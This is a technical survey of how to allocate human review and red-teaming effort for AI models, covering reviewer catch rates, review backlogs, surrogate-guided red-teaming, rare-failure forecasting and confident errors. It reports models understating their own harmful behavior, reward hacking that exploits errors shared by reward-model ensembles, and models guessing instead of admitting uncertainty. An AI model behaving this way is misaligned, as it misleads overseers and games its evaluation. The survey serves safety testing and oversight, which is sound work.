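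A rule that waits for a model's confidence to drop before asking a question may ask too late, when the rest of the work already depends on the uncertain decision. *SWE-Clar* (2026) had two models build software from incomplete requirements, either asking all their questions before writing code or being able to ask throughout the work. Out of 100 tasks, one model succeeded on 30 only when it asked first and on 7 only when it could ask throughout. For the other model, the counts were 29 and 3. The models seem to have had trouble fitting late answers into code they had already written.

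### How many errors reviewers catch

The value of $d$ is easy to overestimate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the coding agent and approved or rejected its commands. Once in each session, the company replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. They caught 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

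The next table puts these rates into the cutoff formula, again with $r=2$ and $L=50$.

| Share of errors caught | Review when confidence is below |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.95 |
| 17% | 0.76 |
| 13.6% | 0.71 |
| 5% | 0.20 |

Approving a command takes seconds, and a bad command can destroy a company's data, so the real figures are very different from 2 and 50. But the table shows how quickly reviews lose value when reviewers stop paying attention.

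Reviewers probably miss many errors because they get so many requests. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. People may look harder at a few large decisions than at many small ones, though plans also give them more to disagree with. If attention is limited, sending people more cases can make them catch fewer errors. Suppose the ten commands the model is least certain about include five bad ones, and the next 50 include one more. If the user reviews only the first ten and catches 17% of the bad commands, they catch 0.85 on average. If reviewing all 60 lowered that rate to 10%, they would catch only 0.60.

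Anthropic used the experiment to justify replacing most approval requests with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%. A developer who adds human review behind an automatic filter should therefore measure $d$ on the cases that get past the filter, because people may miss the same cases the filter misses.

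These figures come from the company and support its own product. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them, so people may be more careful with their own files. Still, the gap is large enough that a developer shouldn't assume $d$ is high without measuring it.

Reviewers can also fail because a case is hard. *DoC* (2026) compared a model with one emergency clinician on 60 simulated emergency conversations. After 30% of each conversation, the clinician's diagnoses matched the reference in 61.7% of cases and the model's in 70.0%. By the end, the clinician's matched in 90.0% and the model's in 80.0%. Early in a conversation, both lacked the same information, so it would have helped to wait for more of the conversation but not to hand over the case. One clinician and 60 conversations are too few to show who is better, but the clinician's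 28-point improvement shows how much the missing information mattered.

A review is worth $d(1-p)L$, so if $d$ falls as cases get harder, the most uncertain cases may not be the best ones to review. Suppose $L=50$ and reviewers catch 80% of the errors at a confidence of 0.8 but only 30% at 0.5. A review is then worth 8 at the higher confidence and 7.5 at the lower one. In that situation, the effort rule should send the hardest cases to a specialist or back for more information, and leave general reviewers with the cases they can correct.

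A developer can measure $d$ by planting known errors among the cases that go to review, as the coding experiment did. About 60 planted errors are enough to estimate a catch rate near 80% to within 10 percentage points. The planted errors should look like the model's real errors and appear both early and late in a shift. If they are much easier to spot than real errors, the estimate will be too high.

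### When many cases become uncertain at once

A review team sized for an average day works only if cases become uncertain independently. But a single outside event can make a model unsure about thousands of cases at once. This happened to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco on December 20, 2025.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. During a major power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. The outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog, and the delayed responses sometimes added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that cars froze and caused traffic jams, and a resident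 told Fortune (2025) that five were crowding the intersection outside his apartment. Waymo gives no figures for the number of requests or the length of the delays.

A backlog grows quickly once requests for review exceed capacity. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 comments an hour and sends the uncertain 3% to moderators, who can review 400 an hour. Then a news event brings in unfamiliar language, and the model becomes unsure about 12% of comments. Moderators now receive 1,200 comments an hour, so the backlog grows by 800 an hour. After three hours, 2,400 comments are waiting, and a new one will wait six hours.

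Waiting adds to the cost of a review, so the cutoff should fall as the backlog grows. In the first example, if the delay raises $r$ from 2 to 8, the cutoff drops from 0.95 to 0.80. The lower cutoff limits the backlog but lets more errors through while the model is working in unfamiliar conditions. Its calibration may also be worse in those conditions, which would make the cutoff less reliable.

When thousands of requests raise essentially the same question, it is often better to deal with the shared cause, because one human decision can settle most of them. Waymo is doing this by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". This is reasonable if the people answering the cars' requests had mostly approved what the cars were about to do, but Waymo doesn't report whether they had. Otherwise, the update removes a check that was catching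 mistakes.

The system also needs something safe to do while a case waits. A platform can hide a comment for an hour with little harm, and a coding agent can work on another part of the task. But a car that stops in an intersection blocks traffic, including emergency vehicles. Waymo eventually paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park. A developer can test such a fallback before release by replaying a day of real cases, with several times as many cases below the cutoff as usual, and recording how long each of them waits.

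## Dividing red-teaming effort

Red-teaming is deliberate testing for harmful or wrong behavior, usually before a model's release. Unlike reviewers, who check outputs as they arrive, a red team chooses its own cases, so it has to predict where the model will fail. Most methods for this use either a surrogate model's uncertainty about where the tested model will fail or the probability the tested model assigns to a harmful output. Few use the tested model's stated confidence.

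### Why a model's own confidence is a poor guide

Accurate self-reports of where a model is likely to misbehave would save a lot of testing, but the models in *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) predicted their own behavior poorly. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often models did things such as lying under pressure or giving in to a user's pushback, then asked the models to predict those rates. Across nine evaluations, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with the measured behavior. Showing a model the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking it the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The models also put their own rates of harmful behavior 15 percentage points below those of a generic agent. A red team that relied on these predictions would test too little and in the wrong places.

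The average measured behavior of *other* models did much better, with a correlation of 0.53. This is a good argument for surrogates that learn from earlier test results, though it doesn't hold everywhere. The correlation was 0.89 for reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task) but −0.09 on one test of whether agents follow a company's policies.

Models are better at predicting their own refusals. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, then gave them the request in a new conversation. Their predictions were 80.0% to 95.7% accurate, but how useful the confidence ratings were for finding errors depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave less than top confidence on about 15% of its predictions, and by Gondil's figures these included about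 two-thirds of its errors. GPT-5.2 did so on 13%, but these included only a fifth of its errors, so checking them would have been little better than checking at random.

In 60 of its 63 errors, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted that it would refuse a request and then answered it. These are the cases a red team most needs to find, and a rule that skips requests the model predicts it will refuse would miss them.

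### Fitting a surrogate to test results

*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents an early method of this kind. Its surrogate is a *Gaussian process*, which predicts the result for an untested input from the results for similar inputs and gives each prediction a standard deviation.

The researchers started with a large pool of possible inputs to a chatbot and a classifier that scores how offensive a reply is, where a score above 0 counts as a failure. After each batch of tests, they refitted the surrogate and looked for the inputs $u$ with the highest *expected improvement*,

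$$\mathrm{EI}(u)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max\bigl(f(u)-\lambda g(u)-b,\;0\bigr)\bigr].$$

Here $f(u)$ is the unknown score, $g(u)$ measures how much the input would add to the similarity among the failures found, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for that similarity, and $b$ is the best value so far. Ordinary optimization would search for ever higher scores, but Lee and colleagues count every failure as 0 when they compute $b$, so a new failure can be an improvement even if it is milder than earlier ones.

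Expected improvement favors uncertain inputs. An input with a predicted score of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a 16% chance of failing, and so does one with a predicted score of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With $b=0$ and no similarity penalty, the second has five times the expected improvement, because if it fails, it may fail badly.

The table shows the share of 20,000 tests that made the chatbot BlenderBot-3B fail. The last two columns also use a score for how offensive the input itself is.

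| Pool of inputs | Random | Surrogate | Most offensive inputs | Surrogate with input score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model BLOOM | 0.8% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Written by the model OPT | 4.2% | 11.4% | 41.5% | 52.5% |
| ConvAI2 | 1.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2% | 50.2% | 57.2% | 57.5% |

The surrogate found 2 to 13 times as many failures as random testing. But on two of the five pools, just testing the most offensive inputs did about as well as the full method. Anyone adopting a surrogate should therefore compare it with a simple rule like this as well as with random testing.

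### ProEval

Lee and colleagues' surrogate learned only from the model under test. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind project, starts its surrogate with results from other models. If earlier models tended to fail two questions together, then when the new model fails one, the surrogate raises its estimate of the chance that the model will fail the other. For questions with no earlier results, the surrogate relies on their similarity in meaning to other questions.

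To find failures, ProEval first narrows the pool. With $\mu(x)$ as the predicted failure score of input $x$ and $\sigma(x)$ as its standard deviation, it keeps the inputs for which

$$\mu(x)+\beta\sigma(x)\ge\lambda,$$

and then tests the one with the largest $\sigma(x)$. Suppose $\lambda=0.5$, $\beta=1$ and there are three questions, with predictions of 0.8 ± 0.1, 0.4 ± 0.3 and 0.1 ± 0.35. The sums are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.45, so the rule drops the third question and tests the second. The first is more likely to fail, but the surrogate would learn less from it. The choice of $\beta$ matters a lot. With $\beta=0$ the rule would test the first question, and with $\beta=1.2$ it would test the third.

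ProEval can also give the selected questions to another model as examples for writing new ones. Huang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash this way, using Gemini 3 Pro to write the questions, with a limit of 100 tests. The table shows the share of tests that found a failure.

| Source of the tests | General reasoning | Grade-school math |
|---|---|---|
| Existing questions, random | 17.3% | 7.0% |
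| Existing questions, chosen by ProEval | 48.0% | 30.0% |
| New questions, no examples | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| New questions, random examples | 22.3% | 6.3% |
| New questions, examples chosen by ProEval | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| Same, with a rule that varies the topic | 26.0% | 31.3% |

Huang and colleagues summarize ProEval's gain as finding 2 to 5 times more failures than other ways of generating questions. That holds for math, but on general reasoning ProEval found at most 1.3 times as many failures as generation without examples, and fewer once it varied the topic. The weak reasoning result may be specific to the model that generated the questions. When five other models wrote them, ProEval's chosen examples led to 2.6 to 3.7 times as many reasoning failures as no examples.

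ProEval can also estimate a model's overall failure rate from a few tests. It averages the surrogate's predictions over the whole benchmark and then runs the test that would most reduce the variance of that average. To get within 1 percentage point of the true rate on four benchmarks, random sampling and two older active-testing methods needed 8 to 65 times as many tests as ProEval, which often needed only one or two.

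An estimate that good after one or two tests must come mostly from the other models' results. In Huang and colleagues' figures for nine benchmarks, plain random sampling of 1% of the questions was off by an average of 6.7 points. With the same budget, the surrogate was off by 2.7 points when questions were chosen at random and 1.5 when they were chosen to reduce uncertainty. So roughly three-quarters of the improvement came from the other models' results and a quarter from choosing the questions.

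This matters for red-teaming, which often looks for behavior that nobody has tested before. When ProEval had no earlier results on a benchmark and relied on similarity in meaning, it beat random sampling on six of the nine benchmarks. But it did so badly on the other three that its average error was 7.1 points, slightly worse than random sampling. Using earlier results from models that fail on different questions than the tested model increased the error by up to 100 times, so ProEval groups models by their pattern of failures and gives no estimate if a group has fewer than three models.

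### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A failure that happens once in 100,000 queries will probably not appear in 1,000 tests, but a popular chatbot could produce it every day. The Anthropic study *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts such failures from tests in which none occurred.

They rely on each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer to it shows the behavior. A query that has produced only safe answers can still have an elicitation probability of 0.1%. The researchers measured this either from the token probabilities of a particular harmful answer or by sampling many answers and counting how many showed the behavior.

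Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large $n$ a transformed version of $Q(n)$ lies on a straight line:

$$\ln\frac1n=a\psi+b,\qquad \psi=-\ln\bigl(-\ln Q(n)\bigr).$$

This is the same as $-\ln Q(n)=Cn^{-k}$ for some constants $C$ and $k$, so each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\ln Q(n)$ by the same factor. This form also keeps the forecast below 100%.

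Suppose the probability is 0.24% at the top 1 in 100 queries and 1.7% at the top 1 in 1,000. Then $-\ln Q$ falls from 6.03 to 4.07, a factor of 0.675, and the forecast multiplies by that factor twice more.

| Top 1 in | $-\ln Q$ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.03 | 0.24% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4.07 | 1.7% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.75 | 6.4% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.86 | 15.6% (forecast) |

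In 100,000 queries, the developer should therefore expect one that produces the behavior about 16% of the time. Small measurement errors change this forecast substantially. If the second measurement had been 1.2%, the forecast would be 9%, and if it had been 2.4%, the forecast would be 24%. Jones and colleagues reduce this problem by fitting the line to the ten highest probabilities instead of two points, but they acknowledge that the result still depends on which queries happen to be in the test set.

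They tested the method on queries that ask Claude models for dangerous instructions, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the results for up to 500,000. The table gives the average error, in powers of ten, for this method and for a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities.

| Forecast | Tail method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
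| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts in that row were within a factor of ten. A minority of very bad forecasts must therefore account for much of the average. With 900 queries used to predict 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The tail method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

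Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact answer. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one query would have more than a 50% chance of producing the term.

The forecasts can also help a red team decide how to use its computation. Jones and colleagues considered a red team with a fixed amount of computation that can generate many queries with a small model or fewer with a large one. Forecasts based on a trial of each option picked the better one in 63% of 223 settings, while always choosing the option that was better more often would have been right in 54%. This advantage is modest, but the forecasts were right 79% of the time when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, which is when a wrong choice matters most.

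The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries. That may be reasonable for ordinary users, but attackers change their approach when one fails. Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, and a widely used model answers far more queries than that range covers.

Measuring small probabilities takes many samples, and some newer work tries to reduce the number. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the difference. It estimated probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only about a 5% chance of containing such an output. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) divides effort while the model is still writing,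 giving more continuations to partial answers that look more likely to end in the rare event and fewer to the others. Without this method, estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000 could take about a million samples.

### Covering new areas and pursuing known weaknesses

A red team that has found a weakness has to decide whether to explore it further or test something else. Several methods from 2026 make this choice by *Thompson sampling*. For an area with $n$ tests and $f$ failures, the method draws a plausible failure rate at random,

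$$\theta\sim\mathrm{Beta}(f+1,\;n-f+1),$$

and tests the area with the highest draw. The distribution is wide when there have been few tests, so a little-tested area sometimes gets a high draw.

Suppose a model has failed 4 of 10 tests on billing and passed its only test on medicine. Medicine gets the higher randomly drawn failure rate 36% of the time. If the model had passed ten medicine tests instead of one, this would happen less than 2% of the time.

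*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a system from Microsoft Research, combines this with a fixed schedule. It first tests each of 12 risk categories once. Every fourth test draws on a known case from an existing benchmark. For the rest, CART takes a weakness-pursuit branch with a probability of 0.55 and otherwise picks from all the eligible kinds of test. Thompson sampling chooses the category in both branches, so the 0.55 mostly affects how CART tests a category rather than which one it tests.

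CART found more failures than replaying the benchmark cases unchanged, for every model with results to compare. But CART also generated new tests, so the comparison doesn't show how much its allocation rule contributed.

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because all its rules select from the same 824 recorded trials of a GPT-4o airline agent on 70 scenarios. Each scenario has a fixed impact score from 1 (looking something up) to 5 (an action that can't be undone). The proposed rule samples a failure rate for each scenario, multiplies it by the impact score, and runs the scenario with the highest product. One version also predicts failures from features of the scenario, such as whether it involves a payment.

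The table shows how much impact-weighted failure each rule found, as a share of the maximum possible with that number of trials.

| Rule | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Highest impact × failure rate so far | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
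| Thompson sampling with impact | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Same, with scenario features | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

With 50 trials, most of the gain came from focusing on scenarios that had already produced failures and knowing the impact of those failures. Thompson sampling without scenario features did no better than the simple product in the third row. That rule treats untested scenarios as certain to fail and picks at random a tenth of the time, but otherwise ignores uncertainty. Using uncertainty helped more with 300 trials, where the simple rule still picked at random just as often, however many results had come in. A team with a very small budget may therefore do nearly as well with a list of impact scores and a count of failures.

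The measure also makes rules that repeat scenarios look better than they are. Every failed trial counts, so running one always-failing scenario ten times scores as high as finding ten different failures. There were about 12 recorded trials per scenario, so 50 trials chosen by a rule could have come from only four or five scenarios. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't mean finding more kinds of failure.

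Automated search can get stuck in the same way. *Active Attacks* describes how systems trained to find harmful outputs stop exploring once they have found a way to get a high reward. Its method periodically retrains the tested model on the failures found so far, so that the search moves on to new ones.

Adaptive testing also makes the overall failure rate hard to interpret. Suppose a model fails half the tests in one area and 1% in each of nine others. Dividing the tests equally would give a failure rate of 5.9%, but putting 80% of them in the weak area would give 40.2%. To estimate a rate for the model as a whole, a developer can weight each area's failure rate by the share of users' requests that fall in that area. Even that estimate depends on how the tests are written and judged. When Zhang and colleagues changed the models that wrote and judged the tests but kept the tested model the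 same, the measured failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%.

An area may get few tests only because it looked safe early on. In the example of billing and medicine, Thompson sampling almost stops testing medicine after ten passes, but a model that fails a quarter of all medical tests would pass ten in a row about 6% of the time. The developer can avoid stopping too early by setting a minimum number of tests for each area where a failure would be serious. To rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, the developer needs 59 randomly chosen tests without a failure.

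## Finding the confident errors that escape

Suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs, of which 5,000 are wrong. Reviewers check the least confident 10% and catch 3,000 errors. The other 2,000 errors are among the 90,000 outputs that nobody reviews, so about 2.2% of those outputs are wrong. Reviewing more outputs in order of increasing confidence would find some of these errors, but reviewers would reach the most confident ones last.

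### What a random audit can establish

A random audit of 1,000 unreviewed outputs should find about 22 errors, though the count could easily range from 13 to 31 by chance. If it finds 22, the total among the 90,000 is probably between 1,250 and 3,000. The audit corrects only about 22 of the 2,000 errors, so its main use is to measure how many the rule misses. It may also deter a model from inflating its confidence.

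An audit can find no errors even when some exist. If a share $p$ of the unreviewed outputs is wrong, the chance that $n$ random ones contain no errors is $(1-p)^n$. With $n=1{,}000$, this chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%, so at 95% confidence up to about 270 errors may remain. Lowering that limit to 100 would take about 2,700 random checks that find no errors.

This calculation assumes that auditors recognize every error they see. If they catch only a share $d$, the limit is roughly

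$$\frac{3N}{nd},$$

where $N$ is the number of unreviewed outputs. With $d=0.8$, the limit rises from 270 to about 340. With the 13.6% catch rate that Anthropic measured among Claude Code's testers, it would be nearly 2,000, so a clean audit would be only weak evidence against the 2,000 errors in this example. Auditors therefore need more time per case than ordinary reviewers, and some planted errors to show how many they catch.

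A random audit can also miss a small cluster of errors. If 90 of the outputs concern one rare drug and half of them are wrong, an audit of 1,000 outputs has about a 61% chance of missing all 45 errors. As in red-teaming, a developer can sample serious topics more heavily and reweight the results.

The audit shows how many errors escape but not why the model was confident in them. The cause matters because a check that exposes one kind of confident error can be useless against another.

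### False beliefs learned in training

A model can be confidently wrong because it learned something false from its training data. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls a wrong answer a *delusion* if the model's confidence in it is above its average confidence in right answers on the same test. The table shows the share of wrong answers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, that were delusions under each of four confidence signals.

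| Model | Error rate | Answer probability | Agreement among samples | P(True) | Verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 48.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.7% | 23.4% | 41.9% | 71.9% | 29.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.8% | 25.5% | 20.1% | 35.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.4% | 32.2% | 53.2% | 77.8% | 38.8% |

The larger models made fewer errors, but on three of the four signals a larger share of those errors was confident. When confidence was measured by agreement, confident errors rose from 5.8% of all answers in the smaller Llama model to 9.2% in the larger one, although the two models also come from different releases. The table is less useful for choosing a signal, because each column uses a different cutoff. When a signal gives most answers the same top value, the cutoff, which is the average for right answers, lies just below that value,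 so every error at the top counts as a delusion.

To see how such errors form, Xu and colleagues trained models on questions about invented entities, where earlier knowledge couldn't interfere, and mixed in wrong answers. Confident errors increased quickly with the share of bad data when the wrong answers clustered on one alternative. When they were scattered, the model still made mistakes but was seldom confident in them. Consistent errors also do more harm than scattered ones in self-labeling.

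Some confident errors appeared even with no wrong answers in the training data. For each one, the data contained an average of 27 similar questions whose correct answer was the one the model wrongly gave. After the researchers removed the closest matches and retrained, the error rate fell from 6.8% to 3.8%, and confident errors fell from 0.7% to 0.1% of all answers. But they chose what to remove based on the errors the model had made, and they report no comparison with removing the same number of other examples. The result supports the idea that similar questions interfere with each other and cause some of these errors, but a developer couldn't use this method without first knowing which answers were wrong.

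These errors are also hard to correct by prompting or fine-tuning the model. When Xu and colleagues asked models to reconsider, the models kept their confident wrong answers more often than their other wrong answers. Fine-tuning models to say "I don't know" had less effect on confident errors than on other errors.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

A model with a firm false belief will usually give the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how well common signals detect such errors, whatever their cause. It counted an error as *self-consistent* if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's single most likely answer. The table shows the range of AUROCs across two sets of questions and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

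| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy could not detect these errors, because the researchers selected them for having no variety among the samples. The worse results for answer probability and P(True) are more informative, since the researchers didn't use either measure to select the errors. Probes did best, but the researchers had trained them on labeled errors of the same kind from the same dataset. When the probes were trained on one dataset and tested on the other, their scores on self-consistent errors ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 with one model and from 0.79 to 0.88 with two.

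In Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly as models grew, while other errors became much rarer. If a small model makes 300 ordinary errors and 100 self-consistent ones per 1,000 questions, and a larger model makes 100 of each, checking whether samples agree can reveal at most three-quarters of the small model's errors and half of the larger one's. A signal that worked on the smaller model may therefore rank the larger one's errors less accurately. The models tested date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

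### Slips on facts the model knows

Models sometimes make confident errors about facts they can state correctly. Two studies with the same lead researcher looked for these errors by first testing what each model knew. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) gave the model three examples and then asked a question plainly. They collected its most likely answer and five randomly sampled ones, and counted the fact as known if all six were right. They then asked the same question after a different introduction and looked for wrong answers. One introduction imitated a child who wanted help with a school project. Another, which contained spelling mistakes, described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test.

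The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between the two likeliest tokens and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors on facts the model knew were still classed as certain. Instruction tuning made this worse. In the base Mistral model, about 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had one of 0.9 or more.

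The Alice and Bob introduction is a doubtful test of error. It describes Bob as the weaker student and says he only needs to pass, so a model that gives Bob a wrong answer may be following the scenario. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) therefore added neutral introductions, such as an instruction to answer clearly and accurately, and the errors remained. With the neutral introductions, three models wrongly answered 3.7% to 5.2% of the TriviaQA questions whose answers they knew, compared with 4.2% to 6.4% with Alice and Bob. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the error rates with neutral introductions were 7.1% to 10.6%.

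*HACK* also tested whether the facts it classified as known were actually stored in the model. The researchers shifted the model's activations in a direction associated with factual answers, which should help only if the fact is stored. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts, compared with 5% to 7% of the errors on facts the model had never answered correctly in six attempts. The difference supports the classification, though the method left most errors on known facts uncorrected.

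Between 9% and 43% of those errors were made with high certainty, depending on the model, dataset and measure. For Mistral, with certainty measured by token probability, the share was 17.6% on TriviaQA and 39.6% on Natural Questions. Multiplying these shares by Mistral's error rates with neutral introductions shows that it was confidently wrong on roughly 0.9% and 3.6% of the questions it knew. These percentages are small, but a developer's tests would have shown the model to be reliable on those questions.

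*HACK* scores a method by the share of high-certainty errors on known facts that it detects or corrects. Existing methods caught these errors less often than other errors. Prompts that told the model to reflect did worst. Methods that withhold uncertain answers did next worst, although they did well on errors in general. Probes were more consistent, and a probe trained with extra examples of these errors improved on the existing methods by 1% to 5%. The poor result for uncertainty-based methods partly follows from the definition, since the researchers chose errors with high certainty and then tested methods that look for low certainty. But it shows that a method can do well on average and still fail on nearly all of the errors that matter most to an effort rule.

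Asking the question again without the surrounding text and comparing the two answers might expose many of these slips. It would have revealed the conflict in both studies, because they only used questions the model had answered correctly when asked plainly. Neither study tested this as a review rule, and it would take more work in a long conversation where the question depends on what came before. It also wouldn't expose a false belief, because the model would give the same wrong answer to the plain question.

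The main weakness of both studies is that the researchers induced the errors by changing the introduction. They tested models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on short factual questions, so the rates are weak evidence about a frontier model writing code or advising a patient.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A model can also be confident because it is extending a pattern far beyond its training examples. Suppose several classifiers were trained on inputs between −3 and 3, and each gives the probability $S(ax)$, where $S$ is the sigmoid function, $x$ is the input and $a$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. At $x=1$, their probabilities range from 60% to 65%. At $x=20$, far outside the training range, they are all above 99.9%. Comparing the classifiers wouldn't reveal the problem, because they agree more closely at $x=20$ than at $x=1$.

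Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires a signal that doesn't come from the model's answer, such as the distance between an input and the nearest training examples. The main drawback of this kind of detector is false alarms. Suppose 900 of the 90,000 unreviewed outputs in the first example answer unfamiliar requests, and 180 of those are wrong. A detector that flags 80% of unfamiliar requests and 5% of ordinary ones would send 5,175 outputs to reviewers, and 86% of these would be answers to ordinary requests. About 235 of the flagged outputs (4.5%) would be wrong, which is twice the rate that random checks would find, so the detector is still worth having in this example.

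An input can also be unfamiliar without looking unusual. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. The words are all common, so a detector that compares topics or vocabulary might not flag the question.

### Errors that every member of an ensemble shares

The method described earlier, which discounts uncertain rewards by penalizing disagreement among reward models, fails if all of them make the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* with 25 reward models per task. They trained five base models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each five times. On familiar data the reward models had nearly the same accuracy, but they disagreed more once a language model had trained against one of them.

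Ensembles of reward models chose better summaries than a single reward model did. When the researchers selected the best of many summaries, a single reward model's choice beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five reward models built on the same base model and 90.0% for five built on different ones. But penalizing disagreement by subtracting the standard deviation from the average score usually did no better than using the plain average, so the results give only weak support for such a penalty.

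Training also exploited errors the reward models shared. About 8% of the answers in the human preference data for a chat assistant were lists, and people were no more likely to prefer them. After training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Training against the individual reward models produced the same changes, so disagreement among them was little help in detecting these errors.

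Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why. Suppose the error of judge $j$ is $c+u_j$, where all judges share $c$ and each has its own independent $u_j$. With $J$ judges, the variance of the average error and the expected disagreement are

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The shared error doesn't appear in the second formula. The table compares two panels of four judges.

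| Shared variance | Individual variance | Disagreement | Variance of the average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

The first panel is much less reliable, but its members agree much more, so an effort rule based on disagreement would send fewer of its cases to people.

Adding judges helps little once their errors are correlated. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, $J$ judges are worth

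$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho=0.5$, ten judges are worth 1.8, and no number of judges is worth more than 2. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a paper on the same problem, reaches a matching conclusion about training: *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing ensemble with a shared bias leads to the model that best fits the biased average reward.

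No analysis of the scores alone can reveal the shared error. If every judge overrates lists by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if lists really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that the developer needs an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings or an exact test. That measure also has errors, and if the developer treats it as the truth, its noise looks like an error that all the judges share. Two outside measures with independent errors avoid this problem, so a test suite combined with human ratings is better than two similar language models.

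### Why models guess

Many wrong answers are guesses that the model could have withheld. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading encourages such guesses. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing never scores worse than admitting uncertainty, and a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

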